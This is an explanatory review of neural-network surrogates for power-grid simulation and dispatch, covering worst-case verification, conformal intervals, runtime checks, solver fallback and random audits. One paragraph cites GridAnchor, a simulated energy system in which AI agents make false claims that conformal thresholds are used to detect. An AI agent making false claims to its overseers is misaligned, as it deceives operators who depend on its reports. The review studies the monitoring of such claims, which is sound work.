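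One experiment tested the formula's main prediction on a generator connected to an infinite bus. To separate the effect of the grid from that of training, it added an artificial error directly to the generator's current instead of using a neural network. The largest error was almost identical on a strong grid (0.01995) and a weak one (0.01997), but the largest resulting deviation was 2.3 times as large on the weak grid (0.01801, compared with 0.00775). The paper's statement that good stand-alone accuracy does not guarantee accuracy in a simulator rests mainly on this experiment. The experiment demonstrates the mechanism convincingly, but it does not show how often trained surrogates fail this way.

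### Where trained machine models go wrong

Ellinas and colleagues tested trained networks separately, against a reference solver, for three models of a synchronous machine. The second-order model has only the rotor's angle and speed as states, and the fourth- and sixth-order models add electrical states inside the machine. Each network had three hidden layers of 64 units and trained on trajectories of 0.2 seconds.

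For each model, the researchers compared random sampling with searches that adjust the starting state and disturbance to increase the error. Each method could evaluate 100 trajectories. The searches found larger errors than random sampling for all three models, and narrowing the range of conditions substantially reduced the largest error. The worst cases therefore probably lie near the edges of the operating range, where some variables change much faster than others. With so few evaluations, the searches may have missed larger errors.

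For the sixth-order model, the residual rose in short bursts during fast changes, while the trajectory error accumulated into a visible drift, even when the residual was small. For example, if the predicted angle changes 0.01 radians per second too fast, the residual stays at 0.01, but after ten seconds the angle is wrong by 0.1 radians.

Among the quantities passed to the simulator, the quadrature-axis current had the largest mismatch. It is one of two current components measured along axes that turn with the rotor, and an error in angle rotates these axes. For example, if a current of 1.0 lies entirely along one axis, an angle error of 0.05 radians changes that component by only 0.1% but creates a false current of 0.05 along the other axis.

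They then quantified the uncertainty in this current with conformal calibration, which uses errors on held-out cases to put an interval around each new prediction. They aimed for 95% of intervals to contain the true value, but with few calibration cases the standard method fell short. A more cautious version was more reliable but gave wider intervals. The average width was between 0.09 and 0.10 per unit, or nearly 0.05 on either side, more than twice the artificial error in the grid experiment. Even correct 95% intervals would not supply the ε in the formula, because ε must hold at every moment. The calibration data were also simulated rather than measured.

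Ellinas and colleagues conclude that such surrogates are promising for restricted operating regions but are not yet unrestricted replacements for conventional machine models.

### What a component test can establish

Testing the component alone can measure a surrogate's accuracy for given inputs over a given time, and can rule out a bad surrogate with little computation. That accuracy can hold from one grid to another. In *Physics-Informed Neural Networks in Power System Dynamics*, Ventura Nadal, Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis (2025) used the same trained machine model in three grids and doubled the load at one bus. The table shows how much the rotor-angle error fell compared with the trapezoidal rule.

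| Grid | Replaced machine | Other machines, average |
|---|---|---|
| 9 buses | 40.3% | 12.8% |
| 14 buses | 44.4% | 2.8% |
| 30 buses | 52.3% | 4.0% |

The replaced machine improved by a similar amount everywhere, but the benefit to the other machines varied more than fourfold. A component test could not have predicted this variation.

Such a test also does not show which inputs the surrogate will receive in use. In one experiment in *On Approximating the Dynamic Response of Synchronous Generators via Operator Learning* (2023), the surrogate only "shadowed" a generator. The simulator did not use its predictions and kept sending it correct inputs, so its errors could not feed back through the grid. The inverter networks of Tripathi and colleagues likewise always received recorded voltages. The 2023 study proposes running the surrogate in the simulator's loop, collecting the inputs it receives,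 and then training it further on them.

A successful closed-loop test applies only to the grid on which it was run. In the single-machine experiment, the voltage's sensitivity to an error in current roughly equals the line's reactance. If the connection has two parallel lines, as in the two-bus grid, losing one doubles the sensitivity. A surrogate that passed with both lines in service could fail in the outage that the simulation is meant to study, so engineers need to repeat the test with one line removed.

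## Proving bounds on a surrogate's worst error

The largest error in a test set is only a lower bound on a surrogate's worst error, so testing cannot supply an upper bound, such as the ε that a dynamic simulation needs. Statistical methods can bound the error for most cases but not all. A worst-case guarantee needs a calculation that covers every input in a stated range. This is called neural network verification, and it is possible because a trained network is a fixed formula, so an optimiser can search for the input that gives the largest error or violation.

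### What tests can miss

Suppose a surrogate predicts the flow on a line from a load P as 0.5P + ReLU(P − 0.6), and the line's limit is 0.8. ReLU, a common nonlinear function in neural networks, returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. If an engineer tests loads only up to 0.8, the largest predicted flow is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, so every test passes. Over the full range of loads from 0 to 1, the largest predicted flow is 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9, which exceeds the limit by 0.1.

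With one load, an extra test at P = 1 would have found the violation. But random tests rarely reach the corners of the input range when there are many loads. If 21 loads vary independently, only about one pattern in two million has all of them in the upper half of their ranges, so 100,000 random patterns will probably include none.

### From a neuron to a mixed-integer program

A mixed-integer linear program is an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. It can represent a ReLU exactly. Let u be the neuron's input, z its output and b a variable that is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is not. If u always lies between a negative number u_min and a positive number u_max, the constraints are:

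z ≥ 0

z ≥ u

z ≤ u_max b

z ≤ u − u_min (1 − b)

With b = 0, the first and third constraints force z to be 0, and the second then requires u to be zero or less. With b = 1, the second and fourth force z to equal u, and the first then requires u to be zero or more.

In the example, u = P − 0.6 lies between −0.6 and 0.4. The program maximises 0.5P + z − 0.8 subject to these constraints and 0 ≤ P ≤ 1. With b = 0, the load is at most 0.6 and the flow is at most 0.3. With b = 1, the largest flow is 0.9, at P = 1. Since b can only be 0 or 1, the worst violation is exactly 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1.

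A network with 150 neurons has about 10⁴⁵ combinations of active and inactive neurons, far too many to try them all. A solver therefore fixes some of the binary variables and lets the others take any value between 0 and 1. This relaxation gives an upper bound on the violation for a whole group of combinations. If that bound is below a violation already found, the solver discards the group.

The relaxed bound can be much too high. Suppose a network has two identical neurons, each computing ReLU(P − 0.6), and subtracts one output from the other. The result is always zero, but when b can be a fraction, the constraints allow each output to be as high as 0.4P. At P = 0.6, one output could be 0.24 and the other 0, so the relaxation gives a bound of at least 0.24. If a solver runs out of time, it returns a bound that is valid but may be far above the true worst case.

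### Worst cases in DC dispatch

*Learning Optimal Power Flow* (Venzke, Qu and colleagues, 2020) introduced such guarantees for dispatch surrogates. It used the DC approximation, in which line flows depend linearly on generation and demand, so the limits fit directly into a mixed-integer linear program. Each neural network had three hidden layers of 50 neurons, and every load could vary independently between 60% and 100% of its maximum. The table compares the largest violation across all 100,000 training and test cases with the calculated worst case, averaged over five neural networks per grid.

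| Grid | Generator limits: largest in data (MW) | Generator limits: worst case (MW) | Line limits: largest in data (MW) | Line limits: worst case (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39 buses | 52 | 271 | 37 | 120 |
| 57 buses | 4 | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| 118 buses | 149 | 998 | 16 | 511 |
| 162 buses | 228 | 1,563 | 180 | 974 |
| 300 buses | 475 | 3,659 | 693 | 3,449 |

Across the seven grids in the study, the worst case was on average 6.7 times the largest violation in the data, and for lines on the 118-bus grid it was 33 times as large. These networks had average errors below 1% of each generator's range. On the 57-bus grid, however, the calculation proved that no load pattern in the range can lead to a line overload.

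The slack generator, where the other generators' errors can add up, had the worst breach in 18 of the 35 networks.

The calculations took a few minutes per network on a laptop. Finding the largest distance from the optimal dispatch is harder, because the program must also contain the KKT conditions that define the optimum. Calculating this distance and the worst extra cost took 26 minutes in total for the 118-bus grid, and had not finished after three hours for the two largest grids.

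Venzke and colleagues weakened their guarantees by fixing the state of every neuron that was active in all 100,000 cases or inactive in all of them. This removed over half of the binary variables, but an untested input could still switch one of those neurons. In the flow example, if the tests had stopped at P = 0.5, the neuron would have been inactive in every test, and fixing b at 0 would have hidden the violation at P = 1. Unless other bounds rule out such switching, the true worst cases could be higher than those in the table.

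The worst inputs lay at the edges of the training range. When the researchers kept the same networks but considered only loads between 68% and 92%, the worst cases on three grids fell by more than 80%. An engineer can therefore lower the bound by training on a wider range than the network will be used for. The range can't always be extended upward, because loads above 100% often had no feasible dispatch and so couldn't be labeled.

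### Whether physics penalties lower the worst case

Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis used the same kind of program in their 2021 comparison, where a penalty based on the KKT conditions cut the worst breach of generator limits by about 60%. They also calculated three other worst cases. In the table, "squared penalty" means a penalty only on breaches of generator limits, and distance is a percentage of a generator's range.

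| Grid | Network | Worst line overload (MW) | Worst distance from optimal dispatch | Worst extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39 buses | Plain | 146 | 78% | 10% |
| 39 buses | Squared penalty | 68 | 72% | 6% |
| 39 buses | KKT penalty | 54 | 69% | 9% |
| 118 buses | Plain | 252 | 542% | 13% |
| 118 buses | Squared penalty | 94 | 382% | 9% |
| 118 buses | KKT penalty | 95 | 306% | 7% |
| 162 buses | Plain | 1,224 | 788% | 58% |
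| 162 buses | Squared penalty | 1,209 | 838% | 45% |
| 162 buses | KKT penalty | 475 | 482% | 69% |

The KKT penalty lowered the worst overload and the worst distance on every grid. The paper states that the worst extra cost improved in all three cases, but it rose from 58% to 69% on the 162-bus grid.

These results show that the chosen KKT networks had smaller worst-case violations than the chosen plain ones, but they are weaker evidence that the physics was responsible. The researchers chose the penalty weights that gave the smallest worst-case violation. The plain network had no such weights, and they report no equivalent search for it. Training several plain networks and keeping the best might also have reduced the plain network's worst-case violation. These violations can differ greatly between plain networks. On the 118-bus grid, the worst generator violation was 572 MW in this study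 and 998 MW in the earlier one, which used larger networks and more labelled data.

As with generator breaches, a penalty on generator limits alone achieved much of the same improvement on the two smaller grids, so penalising large breaches may matter more than including the physics. On the 162-bus grid, however, the network with the KKT penalty was the only one in the table that substantially reduced line overloads. None of the penalties made the worst case acceptable for unsupervised use.

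### Errors measured against the AC equations

A surrogate's prediction can exceed a limit and still be correct. If the true flow in the earlier example is 0.9P, the prediction at P = 1 is exactly right and the overload is real. The largest error is 0.24, at P = 0.6, where the surrogate predicts 0.3 instead of 0.54. An optimisation problem that bounds the error must include the true equations as well as the surrogate.

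The AC equations multiply voltages together, which makes this problem much harder. *Global Performance Guarantees for Neural Network Models of AC Power Flow* (Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis, 2022) cites an earlier attempt to find the worst line overload from an AC dispatch network. That problem was still unsolved after five hours, although the grid had only 39 buses. Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis's own networks take voltages as inputs and predict power injections and squared currents, the reverse of an ordinary power-flow surrogate. In this form the true equations are quadratic, and the trained network can replace them inside a larger optimisation problem. Each network had one hidden layer of 25 to 100 neurons. Training and testing used only 250 to 1,000 power-flow solutions per grid, chosen to be as different from each other as possible.

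The method replaces each product of two variables with a new variable, then adds constraints that the true product would satisfy. For example, if two quantities are both at least zero, so is their product. The problem for the 14-bus grid has 398 linear constraints, which gives about 158,000 possible products, too many to include at once. The method starts with a few, adds the ones the solution violates most, and solves the problem again. Every round produces a valid upper bound on the error, and the bound never rises from one round to the next.

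Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis gave the commercial solver Gurobi the same amount of time on the original problem. For active power on the 200-bus grid, Gurobi's bounds were on average about 950 times as high as their own method's. On the 118-bus grid, Gurobi's bounds were 2.2 times as high for active power but slightly lower for reactive power. The researchers do not judge whether either method's bounds are small enough for practical use.

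Each bound on the 200-bus grid took about 40 minutes. The network has 1,090 outputs, so bounding every output's error in one direction would take about a month on one computer. It could take less time, because the tested outputs were among the hardest and several computers could share the work. But the network had only 100 neurons, and a larger one would probably take longer.

### Training against the worst case

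An ordinary penalty counts violations only at the training points. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, 2025) also penalizes an upper bound on violations across the whole input range. It computes this by bound propagation, which encloses each neuron's output between two straight lines and carries these through the layers to the output. The bound is loose, but it is quick to compute and has a gradient, so training can reduce it along with the other losses.

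Products of voltage and current also need a relaxation. If two quantities each range from 0 to 1 and both equal 0.5, their true product is 0.25, but the standard linear constraints allow any value from 0 to 0.5. Halving both ranges cuts the relaxation's largest error to a quarter of its size. Training therefore tightens the bounds on voltages and currents first and later adds generator power, which depends on their products.

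The researchers trained networks for four grids, using 40,000 cases per grid with loads between 60% and 100% of normal. One type of network predicts every bus voltage, and simple formulas then give the currents and generator outputs. After training, a slower verifier calculated tighter bounds within a time limit of 100 or 300 seconds. The table shows this type's breaches of active-power limits, in per unit.

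| Grid | Largest in tests: ordinary training | Largest in tests: worst-case training | Proved bound: ordinary training | Proved bound: worst-case training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | 0.10 | 0.30 | 68.89 | 0.73 |
| 118 buses | 1.21 | 1.48 | 70.98 | 2.32 |
| 300 buses | 3.80 | 3.70 | 171.85 | 17.20 |
| 793 buses | 0.75 | 0.76 | 3,820 | 4.66 |

Worst-case training cut the proved bounds by factors of 10 to 820, but the largest breaches found in tests either hardly changed or grew. The true worst case lies between the largest breach found and the proved bound. On the 118-bus grid, that range is 1.21 to 70.98 after ordinary training and 1.48 to 2.32 after worst-case training, so the true worst case may not have fallen. Worst-case training did make the networks easier to verify, which is useful because an engineer can rely only on the proved bound.

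The highest bounds are a poor guide to real behaviour. On a 100 MVA base, 3,820 per unit is 382,000 MW, about 29 times the total load of the 793-bus grid. Giraud and colleagues attribute such figures to loose relaxations and the time limit. The input range may also widen the gap between the proven bounds and the errors seen in testing. Loads in the test cases tended to rise and fall together, as real loads do, but the proofs cover every combination, including half the loads at their maximum and the other half at their minimum.

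The best result was a proof that the 57-bus network's predicted voltages never imply a line overload. On the 793-bus grid, the bound on voltage violations fell from 53 to 0.35 per unit, which is still too high for operation because it would allow a voltage of 0.60 when the minimum is 0.95. Worst-case training took 28 hours on this grid, compared with 20 for ordinary training.

The proofs cover operating limits but not power balance. The predicted voltages imply a demand that differs from the actual one, and on the 793-bus grid, worst-case training worsened this mismatch, lowering the share of active demand matched at individual loads from 89.5% to 84.9%. The verified line flows therefore describe a state that does not quite meet the actual demand, and the proposed generator settings could produce different flows.

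The other type of network predicts only generator settings. A power flow then computes the remaining variables and restores the power balance. But the verifier cannot analyze the power flow's iterations, so the proofs cover only the generators' active power and voltages. On the 300-bus grid, worst-case training raised this type's largest line overload in tests from 1.20 to 1.77 per unit, and no proof bounds this overload.

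This study shows that penalties at training points did not lead to useful guarantees on these grids. It does not compare physics-constrained models with purely data-driven ones, because the ordinary networks already had penalties for violating limits and, for the voltage type, for power imbalance.

### Using verification to choose training data

Verification can also show where a network needs more data. In *Closing the Loop*, Stiasny, Chevalier and colleagues (2022) tested this on a model of a proposed North Sea offshore grid with five wind farms. Their network has four inputs: the turbines' active and reactive power settings and two control gains. It predicts the damping ratio, a measure of how quickly oscillations die out, for the worst loss of a single turbine. The ratio should be at least 3%, but fewer than 1% of the test points were within 0.25 percentage points of that threshold.

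A mixed-integer program starts from each corner of the input range where the grid is clearly stable or unstable and finds how far the inputs can move before the network's predicted ratio approaches the threshold. The network's classification cannot change within that distance. The procedure draws 200 new cases from outside these regions, solves them with the physical model and adds them to the training data.

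A simpler method worked better near the threshold. It ran the partly trained network on a million random inputs and drew 200 new cases from those with a predicted ratio close to 3%. Verification had excluded only about 40–50% of the input range, so many of the new cases chosen with it were still far from the threshold. The best method near the threshold followed the physical model's gradient from existing cases towards the threshold, without using the network.

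Excluding verified regions is also risky because the proof concerns only the network's prediction. If the network wrongly predicts stability in part of such a region, the procedure takes no new cases there, so the mistake can remain.

Verification was more useful for measuring the regions. Stiasny and colleagues compared the proved distances with estimates from random sampling. One estimate came close to the proved distance after about 1,100 sampled points, but another needed several hundred thousand to get equally close, even though the network has only four inputs.

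### Topology, input range and reference equations

Most of these proofs assume a fixed topology. In the DC dispatch study, the line flows come from a matrix for the intact grid, so each outage would need a separate calculation. At the average solving time of 1.4 minutes, checking all 186 single-line outages on the 118-bus grid would take about four hours, and all two-line outages about 17 days.

A 2026 result covers many outages with one network, but it guarantees convergence, not a bound on error. Rahman and colleagues prove that repeatedly applying an intact-grid network converges after an outage if each step brings any two voltage estimates closer together by at least a fixed factor and keeps them within a set range. On a 118-bus grid, these conditions held for every single-line outage they tested. But the process can converge to a wrong answer, since even a network that returned the same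 voltages for every input would converge after one step.

A proof's usefulness also depends on the input range it covers. In the flow example, a proof for loads up to 0.9 would correctly show no violation, since the largest flow is 0.75, but at a load of 0.95 the flow would be 0.825. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes AC dispatch surrogates among its test problems. Competing verifiers must determine whether violations, including power imbalances, stay below a threshold when the inputs change by a set amount. The benchmark's designers adjust the amounts and thresholds according to how easily a gradient-based search finds a violation, so a successful proof covers a range chosen for its difficulty, which may not match the range of demand a control room has to handle.

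Even a tight bound over the right range holds only for the equations used to prove it. A proof based on the DC approximation does not rule out overloads or low voltages in the AC grid, and one based on the AC equations still depends on the recorded line data. In the earlier example of a wrongly recorded reactance, a proof could guarantee an accurate voltage at loads for which the real grid has no solution.

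## Uncertainty estimates, checks during operation and fallback

Worst-case proofs for AC grids are often too loose for use in operation, and most cover a single topology. The alternative is to check each of the surrogate's answers during operation and send doubtful cases to a conventional solver, the fallback. The check must flag the wrong answers to protect the operator, while flagging few enough cases that the surrogate still saves time.

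### Gaussian processes, ensembles and Bayesian networks

A Gaussian process predicts the result for a new case as a weighted sum of the results for solved cases, with weights that depend on similarity. It also returns a standard deviation, which is small near solved cases and grows with distance from them. Houdouin and Saludjian (2025), in *Gaussian process surrogate model to approximate power grid simulators*, used a Gaussian process to test automatic controllers that the French grid operator RTE is installing to prevent line overloads. Such a test can involve millions of scenarios, and simulating each one can take minutes.

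In one scheme, a Gaussian process predicts the highest line loading as a fraction of the limit, and the simulator runs only if the predicted probability of an overload is between 1% and 99%. If the predicted loading is 0.90 with a standard deviation of 0.04, the limit is 2.5 standard deviations away and the probability of an overload is 0.6%, so the prediction is used without running the simulator. If the predicted loading is 0.95 with the same standard deviation, the probability is 11% and the simulator runs.

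Gaussian processes suit small datasets, though standard versions become slow on large ones. In *Stability-Constrained AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025), a Gaussian process trained on 100 samples from a 39-bus grid classified generator stability correctly in 81% of test cases, compared with 62% for a physics-informed network. With 1,000 samples, accuracy was 88% and 63% respectively. The network barely improved with ten times the data, so it may have been a weak baseline.

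Neural networks need other methods to estimate uncertainty. An ensemble consists of several networks trained from different random starting weights, and the spread of their predictions is used as the uncertainty estimate. A Bayesian neural network gives each weight a probability distribution, so repeated draws of the weights produce a range of predictions. *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (2025) shows that an ensemble can be interpreted as a form of Bayesian inference.

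*Optimization Proxies using Limited Labeled Data and Training Time* (Pareek, Sundar and colleagues, 2024) develops Bayesian networks for problems such as dispatch when labels are few. *PowerModels-ACOPF-AI* (Dhamala, Tabarez and Pandey, 2026) uses one Bayesian network to predict generator settings and a second to predict voltages, on grids of up to 500 buses. When accuracy drops in some region, the second method solves new cases there and retrains, but measuring that accuracy still requires correct answers.

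All these estimates can miss a change that is absent from the model's inputs. In the earlier two-bus example, a neural network that receives only the load predicts the same voltage whether or not a line has failed. Every member of an ensemble would make this mistake, so their predictions would still agree closely. A Gaussian process with the same input would also give the same uncertainty estimate as before the failure.

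Even when the change does appear in the inputs, the evidence is mixed. *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift* (2026), a study of sleep recordings, calls it an open question whether Bayesian averaging makes networks more reliable in unfamiliar conditions.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Ellinas and colleagues used for their machine models, turns past errors into an interval around the next answer. An engineer sets aside solved cases that played no part in training, called calibration cases, and sorts the model's absolute errors on them from smallest to largest. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) gives the rule for choosing one of these errors. With n calibration cases and a tolerated miss rate ε, its rank is:

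k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

The brackets mean rounding up. With 99 cases and a miss rate of 5%, k = 100 × 0.95 = 95. If the 95th smallest voltage error is 0.008 per unit, a prediction of 0.960 gets an interval from 0.952 to 0.968. If the lower voltage limit is 0.95, the operator could accept this prediction, but a prediction of 0.955 would go to the solver.

The rule works because, when the new error is ranked by size among the calibration errors, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. In 95 of them, it is no larger than the 95th smallest calibration error. The rule does not depend on how the model works or how its errors are distributed.

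With 19 cases, k = 20 × 0.95 = 19, so the interval uses the largest error. With 18 cases, 19 × 0.95 = 18.05, which rounds up to 19, but there are only 18 errors. Using the largest of them guarantees only 18/19, or 94.7%, coverage. A finite 95% interval therefore needs at least 19 cases, a 99% interval at least 99, and a 99.9% interval at least 999.

An interval calibrated on the minimum of 19 cases is unreliable, because the 95% coverage is an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have drawn. The chance that the interval's true coverage is below 90% is 14% with 19 cases and 2.5% with 99.

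Each interval also covers only one quantity. If every bus on a 118-bus grid has its own 95% interval, about six voltages per case will fall outside their intervals on average. To cover all buses together, the engineer can calibrate on each case's largest error across the buses, which makes the intervals wider.

*Calibrated Physics-Informed Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) calibrates uncertainty estimates using the residuals of the physical equations, so it needs no labels. Its guarantee therefore applies to the residual, not the voltage error, which can be large near voltage collapse even when the residual is small.

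### Average coverage and stressed cases

The guarantee assumes that the new case and the calibration cases are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Even then, coverage is an average over the conditions in the calibration set. If 5% of cases are stressed, and the interval covers every ordinary case but no stressed one, its overall coverage is 95%. If a disturbance puts the grid into stressed conditions for an hour, coverage during that hour is zero.

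*GridAnchor* (2026) shows a similar effect in a simulated energy system run by AI agents. It uses conformal thresholds to detect false claims by the agents. With a target of 5% false alarms, the measured rate was 5.07% in periods without false claims, but 16.74% for true claims made in the same time step as a false one. The average over all true claims was 7.42%, which implies that about a fifth of them were made in the same time step as a false claim.

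Engineers can vary the width of the intervals with operating conditions. *A Conformal Prediction Framework for Uncertainty Quantification in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2025) divides each calibration error by the model's uncertainty estimate, so intervals widen where that estimate is high. This helps only if the estimate is higher where the model's errors are larger. Engineers can also calibrate separately for stressed cases, but a 95% bound then requires at least 19 solved stressed cases. *GRAPHLCP* (2026) gives more weight to calibration cases near the new one in a graph. This improved coverage in the worst-covered regions, but it can require wider intervals and becomes unstable with few calibration cases.

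How a surrogate is used can also change which cases it receives. *Decision-Gated Surrogate-Assisted Stochastic Optimization with Independent High-Fidelity Certification for Photovoltaic Hosting-Capacity Planning* (2026) compares a purely data-driven surrogate with a physics-informed one for planning solar installations. Their test errors were nearly equal. But when an optimiser used each surrogate to search for good designs, exact simulations confirmed the data-driven surrogate's feasibility classification for only 44.4% of its candidates, compared with 93.4% for the physics-informed one. All the misclassified designs were feasible. An optimiser concentrates on designs close to a limit, where a small error can change the classification.

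### Checks on each answer

The first check is the power-flow residual. *Benchmarking CPU, GPU, and ML Power-Flow Solvers from 14 to 70,000 Buses* (2026) computes it with one independent program for every solver, including conventional ones, so a faulty convergence test in a solver cannot hide a bad answer.

A residual check can restore the warning that an operator loses when a neural network replaces a solver. The two-bus grid has no solution at a load of 1.1, so every answer leaves an imbalance of at least 0.07 per unit, or 7 MVA on a 100 MVA base. A tolerance below that would reject them all. But a surrogate such as CANOS-PF leaves an average imbalance of 4 MVA at each bus on the 118-bus grid even under ordinary conditions, so the same tolerance would also reject many usable answers.

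The check is also much less sensitive to wrong answers that resemble ordinary states. When Kim and colleagues compared voltage errors of equal size on the British grid, errors outside the usual patterns of variation between solved cases produced a median of 1,563 times the imbalance of errors that followed those patterns. Reducing the imbalance can even make a prediction less accurate. When they removed unusual patterns from one model's predicted angles, its largest imbalance fell from 1,823 to 508 MVA, but its angle error rose from 0.37 to 0.50 degrees. The check also passes the two-bus grid's low-voltage solution and any answer that fits a wrong line record.

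A second check tests whether the inputs lie within the trained range. Testing each input separately is not enough. For example, a surrogate might be trained on the earlier dataset of 100 loads, each varying independently by up to 50%. If every load is now at 130% of normal, each is within its range, but total demand is 30% above normal, about ten times its standard deviation in training. Measuring the overall distance from the average training case would also miss the problem. On a scale where typical training cases have a squared distance of 100, give or take 9, this case has 108. Testing total demand as well would catch it.

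Range checks also can't detect changes in anything the surrogate doesn't take as input. *On the robustness of machine-learnt proxies for security constrained optimal power flow*, by Popli, Davoodi and colleagues, studies dispatch surrogates for a 60-bus model of the Swedish grid. These surrogates take only active and reactive loads as inputs, so a range check would miss an outage or a change in fuel prices.

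Distance to the nearest known case is not a dependable signal for deciding which estimates to reject. *Archive coverage constrains abstaining retrieval for transient stability screening* (Cerar, Sodin and colleagues, 2026) estimates how long a short circuit can last before generators lose synchronism, using the most similar cases in an archive of simulations. On data from ELES, the Slovenian grid operator, distance was the best of seven signals for rejecting estimates. On a synthetic 39-bus grid, it was slightly worse than rejecting at random, and the best signal was disagreement among the retrieved cases. An engineer therefore has to test any such signal on the grid where it will be used.

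A third check compares the surrogate's prediction with the linear DC model. In the two-bus grid at a load of 0.6, the DC angle is about one degree off, so a tolerance of five degrees would accept a correct prediction. At a load of 0.99, the DC angle is 28 degrees and the correct angle is 41, so the same tolerance would reject a correct prediction. At 1.1, a surrogate that extrapolates linearly would agree perfectly with the DC model, although no solution exists. The comparison can catch gross errors in angles or active power flows, but not in voltage magnitudes.

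### Fallback when many answers fail

An engineer can choose what share of serious errors may go undetected and set the rejection threshold to match. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) does this for a learned controller of a local grid. It identifies the calibration states in which the controller performs much worse than a reference. If there are 200 such states and the tolerated miss rate is 5%, the threshold is set so that 190 of them have an uncertainty at or above it. In operation, any state whose uncertainty is at or above the threshold goes to a conventional optimiser. As with conformal prediction, the chosen miss rate holds only for states like those in the calibration set.

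The fallback must also finish in time. Suppose a control room screens 10,000 outages, and each exact solution takes 35 milliseconds, about what the solver of Cheng and Dinavahi needed for a French grid snapshot. If the checks reject 150 answers, the fallback takes about five seconds on one processor core. If a disturbance causes the checks to reject all 10,000, the fallback takes almost six minutes, longer than the usual five-minute cycle. With 64 cores it would take under six seconds, but those cores could run the whole screening without a surrogate. An operator who wants full protection in a disturbance therefore still needs the same hardware, and the surrogate saves only electricity and processor time.

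In the Slovenian data, rejections were common even without a major disturbance. Cerar and colleagues' method gives an estimate only if the archive contains a state with exactly the same lines in service. It sends a state to simulation if any estimate is missing or below a chosen duration. The table shows the results for 4,393 states recorded over seven months.

| Threshold | Unsafe states | Unsafe states sent to simulation | All states sent to simulation |
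|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 0 | – | 40% |
| 150 ms | 666 | 92.5% | 51% |
| 200 ms | 2,740 | 97.5% | 81% |

At 100 milliseconds no state was unsafe, but the method still sent 40% of states to simulation because the archive had no match for them. In these tests, the method could also use states recorded after the one it was assessing. When it could use only earlier states, the share of individual fault cases that received an estimate fell from 73% to 56%. An archive frozen at a fixed date had a match for at most 3% of later states, because the same combination of lines rarely returned after a day.

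The matching rule may be stricter than necessary, since every line that changed status was in a neighbouring country's grid. Without the rule, average errors fell in three samples, but the largest error rose by 4.5–22%.

A feasibility check can also reject every answer. *Benchmarking a Grid Foundation Model for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Kemabonta, Ombuki and Abdelnour, 2026) tested Microsoft's GridSFM on synthetic Texas and South Carolina grids and found that every prediction still needed a conventional solver. On the Texas grid, the version with the smallest median cost gap (0.44%) overloaded lines in 24.1% of cases. The largest active-power imbalance at any bus had a median of 89 MW across cases.

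When a check rejects the surrogate's output, the solver must still run, so the time spent on the surrogate is wasted. If the surrogate and its checks take 2 milliseconds and the solver takes 35, the combination is faster than the solver alone only if it rejects fewer than 33/35 of cases, or 94%. *When a neural surrogate cannot accelerate a solver* reports a simulation of a collapsing star that moved so far outside the training data that the check rejected 96.8–99.7% of calls. This exceeded the simulation's own break-even point, so the whole run was slower than with the solver alone.

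People can also serve as the fallback, but they can take on fewer extra cases. In *TokaMind for Power Grid* (2026), sending 37% of grid events to human reviewers raised a classifier's F1 score, which accounts for both missed events and false alarms, from 0.696 to 0.750. Reviewers would have little time for that many cases during a disturbance.

### Missed violations and random audits

Suppose 50 of the 10,000 outages would cause a violation, and the surrogate detects 98% of them and raises a false alarm for 1% of the rest. *Admittance Sensitivity-Informed Modular GP for Scalable Topology-Adaptive Power-Flow Learning* (2026) reports this 98% detection rate for voltage violations after up to three outages on grids of up to 300 buses.

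| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Violation | 49 | 1 |
| No violation | about 100 | about 9,850 |

About 150 cases go to the exact solver, 1.5% of the original work. The solver confirms 49 violations and clears the other 100 cases, but the missed violation is among the roughly 9,850 cases it does not check. The exact results for the flagged cases therefore measure the false alarms but not the misses. If detection fell to 60%, the surrogate would miss 20 violations and flag only about 130 cases, and the operator could mistake the drop in flagged cases for a safer grid.

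Houdouin and Saludjian found the same problem in their tests. The controller limits generation once a power line is nearly full, so the line's loading rises with generation and then stays flat. If the first simulated scenarios all lie on the rising part, the Gaussian process extends that linear trend and predicts, with low uncertainty, overloads that the controller would prevent. Because the uncertainty is low, no further simulation corrects the error.

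Researchers in one study judged it wasteful to simulate random scenarios, since most are harmless. They instead added extra uncertainty that starts at 0.1 and shrinks by a factor of 1.2 at each step, which forces early simulation of scenarios predicted to be close to the limit. In a test with 2,000 scenarios, this method simulated 10.3% of them and misclassified 0.34%. A Gaussian process trained on 130 evenly spread scenarios misclassified 12.8%. However, the extra uncertainty doesn't help when the model predicts that a violating scenario is far below the limit.

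Random audits can find such a violation because they don't depend on the surrogate's prediction. If the control room also solves 100 randomly chosen unflagged cases in each run, the chance of finding a single missed violation is only 1% per run. But if the surrogate misses the same outage all day, the audits have a 95% chance of finding it in 288 five-minute runs. If the surrogate's detection rate falls to 60%, the audits have an 18% chance of finding at least one of the 20 missed violations in the first run and a 91% chance within an hour, which may be too slow during a disturbance.

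An audit that finds no violations still allows for some. Manoharan (2026), in *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift*, gives the number of clean audited cases needed to show, with confidence 1 − δ, that at most a share α of the skipped cases are violations:

n = ln δ / ln(1 − α)

For 90% confidence and α = 5%, the audit requires 45 cases after rounding up. In the example, violations in 5% of the unflagged cases would total almost 500. Lowering α to 0.1% requires about 2,300 audited cases and still allows nine violations.

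Manoharan's method audits a new sample of outages at each operating point. A linear model scores every outage for danger, the audit determines the highest score at which skipping the exact solution stays within α, and the solver checks every outage above that score. The guarantee does not depend on the linear model's accuracy or on past conditions, because the audited outages come from current conditions. A poor model only increases the number of exact solutions needed. The table shows results for a 1,354-bus grid under heavier load than in calibration, with α set to 15%.

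| Screening method | Violations among unchecked outages | Outages solved exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 33.5% | 1% |
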